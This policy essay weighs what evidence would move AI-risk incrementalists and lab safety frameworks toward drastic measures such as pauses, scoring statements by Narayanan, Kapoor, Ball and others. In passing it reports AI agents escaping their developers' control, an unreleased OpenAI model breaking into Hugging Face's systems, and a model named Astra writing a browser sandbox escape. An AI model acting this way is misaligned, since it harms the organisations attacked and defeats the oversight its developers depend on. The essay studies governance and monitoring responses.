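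In a footnote, they then concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This is compatible with the main text, which describes what follows from their theory. But they don't say how much more likely self-improvement would make it that the theory is wrong, or how anyone would know that AI had achieved it. In the essay they had observed that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and had predicted that automation would increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Readers who accept that prediction will have trouble saying when the footnote applies.

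In the guide, the authors also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" and not slightly. That makes early signs of error more valuable. They planned to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project they run for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that would show when agents had crossed the capability thresholds needed for transformative effects in particular fields. They said that crossing these thresholds was necessary but not always sufficient for such effects, and that it would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely.

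This resembles the signposts in RAND's method and usefully adds someone responsible for watching them. The guide doesn't specify the thresholds or what governments should do when an agent crosses one. Narayanan and Kapoor probably wouldn't want governments to respond with a pause. In May 2025, their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published an essay whose subtitle denied that any capability threshold would lead to sudden impacts. If that is right, a leaderboard warning would be a reason to look more closely at adoption.

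### The joint statement of November 2025

*AI 2027*, published in the same month as the normal technology essay, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. At a workshop in July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* team and of Narayanan and Kapoor's group spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The two groups then wrote a joint statement with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

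The statement contains the clearest description of what would refute the normal technology view. It defines "strong AGI" as AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work independently and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or will no longer be useful. They limit this to fairly rapid arrival because they think their framework might still hold if strong AGI arrived more gradually.

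The definition and the deadline earn 2 points, but the condition is hard to use in most other respects. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so a laboratory result would not meet the condition. Test scores would not meet it either. All the statement's signatories thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had cited for their leading 2025 models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this would make the underlying jobs easy to automate, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

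The condition could also take years to be met. The three *AI 2027* authors who took part in the statement gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, so even the people who most expect to be proved right might have to wait until late in the decade. Both sides said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They recognised the need for earlier evidence and said they were working together on ways to tell which future was coming.

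In Asterisk, the signatories agreed on transparency, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers. They thought a rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, and that governments should watch for one. Their remedy was to get information out of the companies quickly. They said secrecy would obstruct any oversight and coordination that proved necessary, but did not say whether these might include a pause.

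### Statements since 2025

Recursive self-improvement moved from a footnote to the centre of the authors' work in 2026. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in Seoul in July that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took the possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, because he thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

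Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* in September, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' control. It was their longest work on AI safety since the original essay, and it offered what they called a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

The same month, Narayanan suggested in a Substack note that governments might regulate "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people. He called this arguably a more important and more tractable target than compute thresholds, superintelligence or harm thresholds. He was commenting on a chart from Anthropic that showed how much of the company's work AI had automated. He argued that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither necessarily leads to faster progress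 or to recursive self-improvement. Even if AI did every task that anyone could specify, people would still do the hard-to-specify work in between. He regarded this human bottleneck as essential to staying in control, and full recursive self-improvement could remove it.

This is a second tentative abandonment condition, and it is easier to check than the one in his remark about cyberattacks, because a regulator could inspect a company and see whether people still approve the main steps in developing a model. But Narayanan says only that there must be "enough" points of oversight, and he doesn't say whether regulation would mean reporting, a licence or a prohibition. He also welcomed a statement from OpenAI that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until this can be done safely. His preference would count against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which relies on a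 definition of superintelligence and a compute threshold.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a nonprofit research organisation, STABL, in November. One of its main tasks is to provide early warnings by measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its founders distrust tests with easily checked answers, on which AI has improved quickly, and prefer to give agents long, messy projects. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents had produced. They plan to repeat the exercise as models improve. A paper that such reviewers accepted would be a much clearer sign than "if recursive self-improvement is achieved", and Narayanan and Kapoor could make it a policy trigger by saying what should happen next. They are expanding the original essay into a book, planned for 2027, which would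 be a good place to do so.

The table shows how the main statements score on the five questions. A statement that doesn't mention preconditions gets no point for them, because its author could still add some later. No statement gets a point for naming a judge.

| Statement | Kind | Threshold | Measure | Preconditions | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's trajectory changes (April 2025) | Vague concession | None | "Change course" | None stated | 0 |
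| Cyber capabilities begin to favour attackers (April 2025) | Tentative abandonment condition | None | Consider "the brakes" | None stated | 1 |
| AI beats trained humans at geopolitical forecasting, or at persuading people against their own interests (April 2025) | Belief update | "Meaningfully" better | None | None stated | 1 |
| A trial shows AI guiding novices to make smallpox (April 2025) | Policy trigger | "Sufficiently compelling" evidence | "Some version of a pause" | Open models lag behind the leading ones, and a pause would affect attackers' access | 2 |
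| AI companies widely defer to AI internally (April 2025) | Belief update | Broad areas of work, up to team-leader level, with no figure | None beyond transparency | None stated | 1 |
| A general assistant works out of the box (April 2025) | Belief update | Good enough to use, by the end of 2026 | None | None stated | 2 |
| AI achieves recursive self-improvement (September 2025) | Belief update | None | None | None stated | 1 |
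| Strong AGI arrives (November 2025) | Belief update | Equal to the best humans, within a decade | None | Someone must deploy it as well as develop it | 2 |
| AI research becomes a closed loop without people (September 2026) | Tentative abandonment condition | Too few points of human oversight, with no figure | Regulation of an unspecified kind | None stated | 1 |

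## What other defenders of gradual adaptation have said

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, Dean Ball expects it but still opposes a ban. Ball is a policy writer who spent five months in the White House in 2025, where he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Later that year, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was at least 80%. A more capable model therefore wouldn't surprise him much, so evidence that could change his position would have to concern something other than capability. His record is a good place to look for such evidence because he has already changed his mind about regulation once and explained why.

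### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. Ball began writing against it about a day after the text came out, and accused the state of trying to strangle AI. He thought its liability rules were premature. He also disliked its use of a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to decide which models it covered, because he expected such thresholds to become outdated. The first version would also have set up a regulator for the leading companies, and Ball feared that teachers' unions, actors and therapists would use any such regulator to block AI that threatened their jobs. Late amendments met some of these objections, and by the end he was only moderately opposed.

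Within about a month of those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was not far off. In 2025 he supported SB 53, which requires large developers to document how they assess and address catastrophic risks. He says o1-preview was part of the reason. He had also reached a better understanding with the people behind SB 1047, and he thought SB 53 was a more sensible bill, although it kept a computing threshold.

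This shows that a demonstration of capability can change Ball's position within weeks, even though he had not said beforehand that a reasoning model would do so. But he came to support only a transparency law, which Narayanan and Kapoor would also accept. He later decided he had been slightly too optimistic about the training method behind o1, so he might have regretted a more drastic response.

Ball told 80,000 Hours that the delay had done little harm, since no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is weak evidence for waiting, because both sides would have predicted a first year without such a catastrophe. People who wanted the bill early expected the danger to come later.

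### Why Ball wants government to react

Ball thinks a democratic government should mostly react to what its citizens want, and that acting early risks locking in a mistake. His main example is open-weight models. He entered AI policy partly to defend them, because he feared that a company such as OpenAI could one day be worth $50 trillion and have enormous power over everyone else. That is less likely if many people can build and run capable systems. But he admits that open models may turn out to be terrible. Because he is unsure, he wants governments to take only small steps until the economics of the technology are clearer.

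Ball makes an exception for quantum computing. Cryptographers have very strong mathematical reasons to think that a large quantum computer would break the encryption now in general use, and they know what kind of replacement to build. He therefore approves of governments setting standards before such a computer exists. He puts parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same group. He seems willing to accept early action if the threat is well defined and the remedy is known. He thinks the threat of an AI system escaping human control doesn't yet meet either requirement.

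Ball also wants more confidence in a forecast before he recommends policy for other people than before he invests his own money. Being 60% or 70% confident is not enough for him, because the remaining uncertainties could change what a policy does. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared this to a doctor who recommends one treatment to patients but would choose another for himself. Ball replied that he would hold back even if he were emperor of the world, because he distrusts his own intuitions and thinks everybody should distrust theirs.

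Confidence in a forecast is different from the probability that the forecast gives to a disaster. A homeowner can be nearly certain that the chance of a fire this year is under 1% and still buy insurance. Ball supports some precautions without requiring 70% confidence that a catastrophe is coming, a standard that would rule out precautions against unlikely disasters. He supports transparency, research into how models work, and identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power, because these would help in many possible futures. In practice, his high standard applies to measures that are useful in one future and have serious drawbacks in the others, which includes every drastic measure. He doesn't say what figure above 70% would be enough.

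Wiblin also objected that if a government waits until the danger is plain, it may not have time to write rules and hire staff before the danger arrives, and it will have had no chance to learn from an early version of the rules. Ball answered that rules written too soon can depend on a wrong guess about the technology.

### Models that learn as they work

Ball's example of such a guess is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills on the job. An AI system might, for instance, have to operate a construction machine that never appeared in its training data. Developers could make this possible by letting a model process far more text at once, perhaps 50 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or by finding an algorithm that lets the model change its own parameters while people are using it. Ball thinks the first method would need little new governance. He says the second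 would pose "a whole different set of risks", and that people should think about governing it quite differently.

A developer's engineers would know which method it had used, and an inspector could find out, so this observation is clear enough to earn a point. Ball doesn't say how much a model would have to learn, who should decide, or what the different governance would be, and the statement scores 1 out of 5.

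He was vaguer about AI systems that could do all the work of AI research. In 2025 he thought they were not especially close. He expected that people would still have to supply the big ideas, that computing power would be scarce for at least five years, and that discoveries would get harder as researchers used up the easy ones. He said he was highly uncertain about what would happen if such systems did arrive. He didn't say they would require different rules.

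### The pause that follows from other people's assumptions

Ball discussed a pause, but as the conclusion of an argument he rejects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI systems will probably kill everyone if companies go on as they are. As Ball describes this view, a model might wake up during training, and the problem of making AI safe might take a century to solve or have no solution. Ball agrees that a global pause follows from those assumptions. He says someone who merely thought rogue AI was a real possibility would want governments to license large purchases of computing power and monitor all the world's computers, as if chips were uranium.

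Ball's statement is unusually direct about measures, but he ties them to assumptions and doesn't say what observation would persuade him that the assumptions were true. He also calls a global pause effectively impossible, so he might not support one even if he were persuaded. The statement therefore gets a point only for its measure.

Wiblin tried a more moderate case, with a 10% risk of losing control, and suggested monitoring, research and transparency. Ball welcomed all of these but thought that a true rogue AI threat would resemble nuclear weapons, where one malicious builder can do irreparable damage, and would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He said he didn't want to assume we live in that world, because the consequences for liberty would be so large. Those consequences are a good reason to demand strong evidence before acting, but they are not evidence about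 whether the threat is real.

### The debate with Max Tegmark

Ball faced a specific proposal in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 podcast debate. Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Tegmark said that in practice he wanted something like the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. Companies would have to give independent experts quantitative evidence that a system's harms were acceptably small.

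Ball first objected to the definition of superintelligence. He expected that by about 2030 there would be a system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and could reason about law better than any person, without threatening anyone. A law against superintelligence might forbid that system. He also argued that researchers would have to build large parts of a dangerous system to find out whether it was safe, and that if only one approved group could do that, it would have a monopoly.

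Ball made two concessions. He said he would be open, depending on the details, to guarantees from AI companies based on empirical tests of their models. Such guarantees could become compulsory testing, though he didn't say a regulator should be able to block a release. He also accepted that lawsuits can't deal with the worst disasters. If a company's model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still recover only a small part of their losses. For that danger, though, he preferred controls outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

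The two men came closest to the main issue when they discussed timing. Ball expected safety standards to grow out of experience over the next decade or longer. Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence arrived, and Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes." He could accept this because he put the chance of AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Someone who put it at 10% could not reasonably follow the same timetable, and Ball didn't say what would raise his estimate.

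He did say that the case for an extinction risk lacked a persuasive account of how extinction would happen, and that any top-down system of regulation has to meet a high burden of proof. But he didn't say what account or proof would satisfy him.

Tegmark argued that AI systems improving themselves without people could progress extremely fast. Ball answered that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and no such loop has run out of control. Tegmark pointed out that people took part in all of those loops, and he compared a loop without them to a nuclear chain reaction. Ball's historical examples would no longer apply once AI research ran without people, which suggests an obvious condition for him to support drastic measures, but he didn't adopt it.

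Evidence of danger would also have to outweigh Ball's distrust of whoever ran the licensing. He imagined the Supreme Court voting on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He expected every vote to be 9–0 that it wasn't, and said the results wouldn't worry him, but he still wouldn't support the law. A panel that included union representatives might reject a useful model because it would put people out of work. Ball's worst fear was tyranny, in which a few people control the tools of violence, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and most people have little power. He thought licensing could make that substantially more likely. Even if he came to think AI was far more dangerous, he would still have to weigh that danger against the danger of licensing.

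### How Ball's position moved in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball (2026) considered what automated AI research might lead to. At one extreme, companies would release noticeably better models every month or two. At the other, they would reach something like superintelligence between a few months and a couple of years after automated research began in earnest. He thought both extremes were real possibilities, but that something in between was most likely. Three months earlier, he had compared self-improvement to ironworking.

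Ball's policy changed much less. He acknowledged that the public was mostly relying on faith in the companies. There were no compulsory standards for the safety or security of the most capable models, and he did not support introducing any "at this time". He doubted that policymakers could design standards well, and he expected advanced AI to change both what standards could achieve and what people would want from them. His position allows for later rules, but a more alarming model wouldn't answer his objection, because it wouldn't make officials better at writing standards.

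Ball proposed that private organisations, overseen by the federal government, should check whether AI companies keep the promises in their published safety policies, much as auditors check company accounts. He saw the need for this after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Within a day, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body existed to settle the dispute. Ball thought the time for such organisations would probably come within a year or two. An insurer could insist on verification even without a new law. None of this is a drastic measure, but Narayanan's conditions also lack anyone to judge whether they have been met, and organisations like these could do that.

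In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a nominally voluntary testing programme for the most capable models. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, quotes Ball as "fairly confident this is a mistake". Later that month Ball wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which argued that the order had created a licensing system in practice, citing that month's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Ball wrote that one major problem was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. This is a strong objection to that licensing system, but it would not apply to one with published requirements.

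Ball moved further in July, when he signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees of the leading AI companies were asking for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build them. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), Ball said he didn't know whether or when a deliberate slowdown might be necessary, but "we need a plan for how we will do it if we need to". He thought it would be negligent not to have one.

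This scores zero on the five questions because Ball names no observation and no particular restriction. But the score doesn't reflect how much his position had changed. In 2025 he had dismissed a global pause as effectively impossible, a belief that could by itself have kept him from ever supporting one. He now wanted governments to find out how to make a slowdown possible.

The latest statement is a personal essay Ball wrote in September 2026, when he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He described "self-sovereign" AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". His estimate of 0.01% was about AI systems killing people on a huge scale, and an escaped agent could run a business without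 doing that, so the essay doesn't strictly contradict it. But he is much more worried in the essay than he was in 2025, when he thought an AI system was unlikely to go rogue unless somebody made it do so.

Ball's beliefs have changed at least twice, after o1-preview and again during 2026. The measures he has asked for have stayed moderate: first disclosure, then outside verification, then a plan for slowing down. When Axios asked him about reporting serious AI incidents, he said he would prefer that there be a policy. He now works for a company that any such policy would affect, which is a reason to want his conditions for supporting drastic measures in writing.

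### Thierer's test for precaution

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, starts from a stronger presumption against regulation. He has long defended what he calls permissionless innovation, under which people may try new technologies unless somebody can make a compelling case against them. He allows for precaution when a harm is probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

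The test looks like an abandonment condition. Each of its four parts is reasonable, but all four are hard to meet at once. A large cyberattack may be probable and immediate, but companies can usually restore their systems afterwards. Permanent loss of control over a very capable AI system would be irreversible and catastrophic, but it would not be immediate for most of the time in which a government could prevent it. If officials wait until it is immediate, they may have only days or hours to act.

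The word "probable" in Thierer's test is also a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can justify a probability for a disaster with no precedent. If they are right, a new kind of catastrophe could never meet the test. Thierer could fix this by naming evidence that would count, such as a certain number of escapes by AI agents within a year. The test consists of four judgements and specifies no figure, judge or particular measure, so it scores 0.

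Thierer's comments in 2026 suggest that passing the test might not be enough. According to The AI Daily Brief, he responded to "Pacing the Frontier" by saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down their own work, but that it was outrageous to ask the government to seek limits on the whole industry. He argued that a global agreement would not constrain China and would leave America more vulnerable. In September, in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman attacked the Sanders bill for its prison sentences, its pause of uncertain length and the control it would give government over computing and speech.

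Only reliable evidence that China was also slowing down, not proof that AI was dangerous, would answer the objection about China. If Thierer accepts that such evidence could exist, his test should include it as a precondition. If he thinks no agreement could ever bind China, his test can justify national precautions at most.

### Cowen's missing model and quiet markets

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asks for a different kind of evidence, a formal model of how AI would destroy humanity. In 2023 he complained that people had worried about this for about 20 years without producing one. Researchers on climate change and epidemics have models whose assumptions other people can dispute and compare with data.

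Anyone could easily check whether such a model had been published, so the demand earns a point for its observation. It is harder to say what would make the model good enough. Tegmark offered something like such a model in his debate with Ball. He and three students had calculated how often people would fail to control a superintelligent system through a popular method, in which AI systems help to supervise more capable ones. He said the method failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Anyone who doubts that figure can question the assumptions behind it, as they could with Cowen's climate models, but unlike with the climate, nobody has data on superintelligent systems to settle the argument.

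Demanding a good theory of the disaster before considering a drastic measure also fits badly with Lindblom's case for small steps, because he said policymakers would not have such a theory. And Cowen asked for a reason to believe in the danger, but didn't say he would support a pause or a licence if he were given one.

His other argument is that if well-informed people expected AI to cause a disaster, some of them would bet on it, and the prices of shares and other assets would reflect this, but they don't. Asset prices have practical advantages as a signpost because they are public, change every day and are expensive to fake.

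Market prices are a poor guide to the risk of extinction, however. A bet that pays only after everybody has died is worth nothing to the winner, so investors who expect extinction have little reason to make it. They might save less and spend more, which would raise interest rates if enough people did it. But rates would also rise if people expected AI to make them much richer, because they would have less need to save, so a rise alone would not show which outcome investors expected. Prices would be a better guide to the risk of a limited disaster, such as an attack that shut down the banks for a month, because investors would survive to collect.

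Ball is willing to bet on his picture of the future in financial markets well before he is confident enough to recommend policy. By that standard, the fall in prices that Cowen discusses would be an early reason to investigate, but not a sufficient reason for a pause. Cowen did not say how large the fall would have to be or what measure should follow it. Each of his two arguments scores 1.

### Hanson's liability rule

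Robin Hanson, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, has long argued that one AI system is unlikely to improve itself suddenly and take over the world. He also thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of descendants whose values differ from ours, and he regards such differences as a normal result of change over long periods. Evidence that AI systems had unusual values would therefore trouble him less than it would trouble Tegmark.

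In 2023 Hanson nevertheless suggested a rule to address fears of a sudden takeover. Courts would award extra damages when an AI system caused harm and showed certain warning signs, such as improving itself, deceiving people on purpose or fighting its owners for control. The owner would pay more if more of these signs were present. This would give companies a reason to avoid small versions of the disaster before a large one could happen.

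Hanson's rule is more specific than what the other defenders offer, because it includes observations, a response and a judge. But the response is damages, which are not a drastic measure. The rule doesn't specify how many cases would make him support a licence or a pause, and it only works if small harmful incidents come first.

### Buterin's conditional pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also prefers decentralised solutions. He wants people to develop technologies that favour defence faster, including cybersecurity and protection against pandemics. Unlike the others, he has described the drastic measure he would choose if this approach failed.

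In a January 2025 essay, Buterin first recommended making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does. He said he would support a "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware if he became convinced that something stronger was necessary. Governments would aim to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time, to give people time to prepare.

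He also explained how this might work. Each large AI machine would contain a chip that let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would apply to every machine, so the bodies would have to authorise all of them or none, and could not exempt a favoured company or country. This partly addresses Ball's fear that restrictions would leave one privileged group in control, but the signatories would still have great power over everyone who uses such machines.

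Buterin describes his measure more exactly than anyone else in this group, giving its size and duration. The weakest part of his statement is the observation that would lead him to support the measure. "Liability is not enough" could mean that courts had failed to punish a serious AI accident, or that AI was improving too fast for any court to matter. He gives no threshold, and he is the one who has to be convinced. His statement scores 1 out of 5, but someone else could greatly improve it by adding a specific observation.

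The measure would also need preparation, because manufacturers would have to install the chips years before anyone used them, and it would not work on computers sold earlier. Eighteen months later, Ball gave the same need for preparation as his reason for supporting "Pacing the Frontier", though without specifying a design.

| Statement | Kind | Threshold | Measure | Preconditions | Score out of 5 |
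|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball: AI models change their own parameters as they work (2025) | Belief update | None | Different governance, not described | None stated | 1 |
| Ball: Yudkowsky's assumptions are true (2025) | Hypothetical, with no observation | None | A global pause | None stated, but he thinks a pause effectively impossible | 1 |
| Ball: a slowdown becomes necessary (July 2026) | Vague concession | None | A slower rate of development | None stated | 0 |
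| Thierer: a harm is probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic | Vague concession | No figures | "Precaution" | None stated | 0 |
| Cowen: someone publishes a convincing formal model (2023) | Belief update | None | None | None stated | 1 |
| Cowen: markets price in a disaster (2023) | Belief update | None | None | None stated | 1 |
| Buterin: liability rules are too weak (January 2025) | Tentative abandonment condition | None | Cut worldwide computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years | None stated | 1 |

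Buterin names a drastic measure he would support. Ball names several, but only as consequences of assumptions he rejects. He doesn't link the evidence he takes seriously to any particular measure. Cowen names only evidence. Hanson names evidence and a response, but the response is higher damages. Thierer names neither an event nor a specific restriction. Narayanan's answer about the smallpox trial, though qualified, is still the only one that links an observation to a drastic measure.

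## Conditional limits in AI developers' own policies

OpenAI and Anthropic are incrementalists in practice, since they release their models step by step and say they learn from each release. They have written more precise conditions for holding back than Narayanan, Ball or the other commentators have. Their policies specify a dangerous capability, a way to test for it, and the safeguards the company must have before it continues. But each policy restricts only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it.

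### Learning from each release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. In the first version of its safety policy, OpenAI (2023) said this experience had helped it improve its safety procedures. It explained its reasoning more fully in 2025. In 2019, when it still expected human-level AI to arrive in a single moment, it had at first held back the full version of GPT-2, a weak model by later standards. By 2025 it expected continuous progress, and it said the best way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

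This applies Lindblom's case for small steps to a product. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes the assumption of continuity. He argues that AI has already gone through several sudden changes, and that current trends in its behaviour could reverse once models are capable enough. Lessons from a weak model might then be misleading about a strong one. Iterative deployment also teaches a company little about models it hasn't released, and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

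OpenAI does allow for slowing down. In *Our principles*, it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to recursive self-improvement. This is a tentative abandonment condition, similar to the one Narayanan suggested ten months later. It scores 1 out of 5 because OpenAI named something to watch for but didn't say how close was too close, who would decide, or how much developers should slow down.

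### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's formal conditions are in its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. The framework is an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky described. OpenAI tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement that could lead to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

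OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds for each area. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI tests its models against these descriptions. If a model reaches High, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have such safeguards during development, or stop developing the model. A group of senior safety staff reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

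The Critical threshold for self-improvement bears most directly on the dispute over drastic measures. A model reaches it either by performing as a superhuman research scientist or by speeding up OpenAI's research so much that, for several months, a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). None of the independent incrementalists has put a figure on self-improvement, as OpenAI has. But a company that waited for the second sign would have built several new generations of models before it could be sure.

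### How the promise to stop has changed

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels, from Low to Critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or below. The 2025 version dropped the two lower levels, with OpenAI saying it wanted two clear thresholds that each led to specific duties. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had helped people compare models, even if they had little practical effect. He had understood Critical to mean that the company should stop training the model and ideally go back to an earlier version.

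The new version is looser. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level, so OpenAI can end the halt by writing the specification and meeting it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical LessWrong post, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. It also argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

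OpenAI also added an escape clause that, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), lets it change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause is understandable, since holding back a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But it applies when competition is fiercest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

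The Critical threshold still scores 4 out of 5, the highest score of any real statement so far. Outsiders can test for the capability, compare the results with a written description, check whether OpenAI has released the model, and look for a competitor's release that would trigger the escape clause. The threshold loses one point on who judges, because OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

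California's SB 53 gives such policies some legal force. A large developer must follow the safety framework it has published, but may change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties and adds loss of control to the risks it assesses.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

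Anthropic made a firmer promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It would temporarily stop training more powerful models if a model's capabilities required a higher AI Safety Level whose standards the company couldn't yet meet. Anthropic defined these levels on the model of the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level for the first time, because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It released the model with added protections against theft and filters against dangerous questions. The policy had led to better safeguards without a pause, which is how if-then commitments are supposed to work when a company has prepared in time.

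Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, largely dropped the promise to stop even if its competitors did not. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that tests had often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could hardly reach the highest security standards without help from governments.

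Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought the change understandable but worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when the alarm would be raised. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, and it also supports binding all developers at once. When a company says it can't stop unless its competitors do, it gives governments a reason to consider a drastic measure, even if it isn't asking for one.

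The 2023 promise earned points for its observation, threshold and measure. The 2026 version earns one point for its measure and one for the precondition about leading the race, which outsiders can roughly check by comparing companies' models. It earns none for the "significant" risk of catastrophe, because Anthropic would be judging itself.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In August 2026, after several days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached its framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. No earlier model had gone beyond High.

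A model reaches Critical in this area if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

By 1 September, OpenAI was sure of its rating for Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment by experts,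 it produced a web page that could break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the user's computer. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute supported both ratings.

#### What OpenAI did

At this level OpenAI needed safeguards against criminals using Astra and against the model taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. The second danger also applied inside the company, because Astra could do damage before its release. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. It also began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

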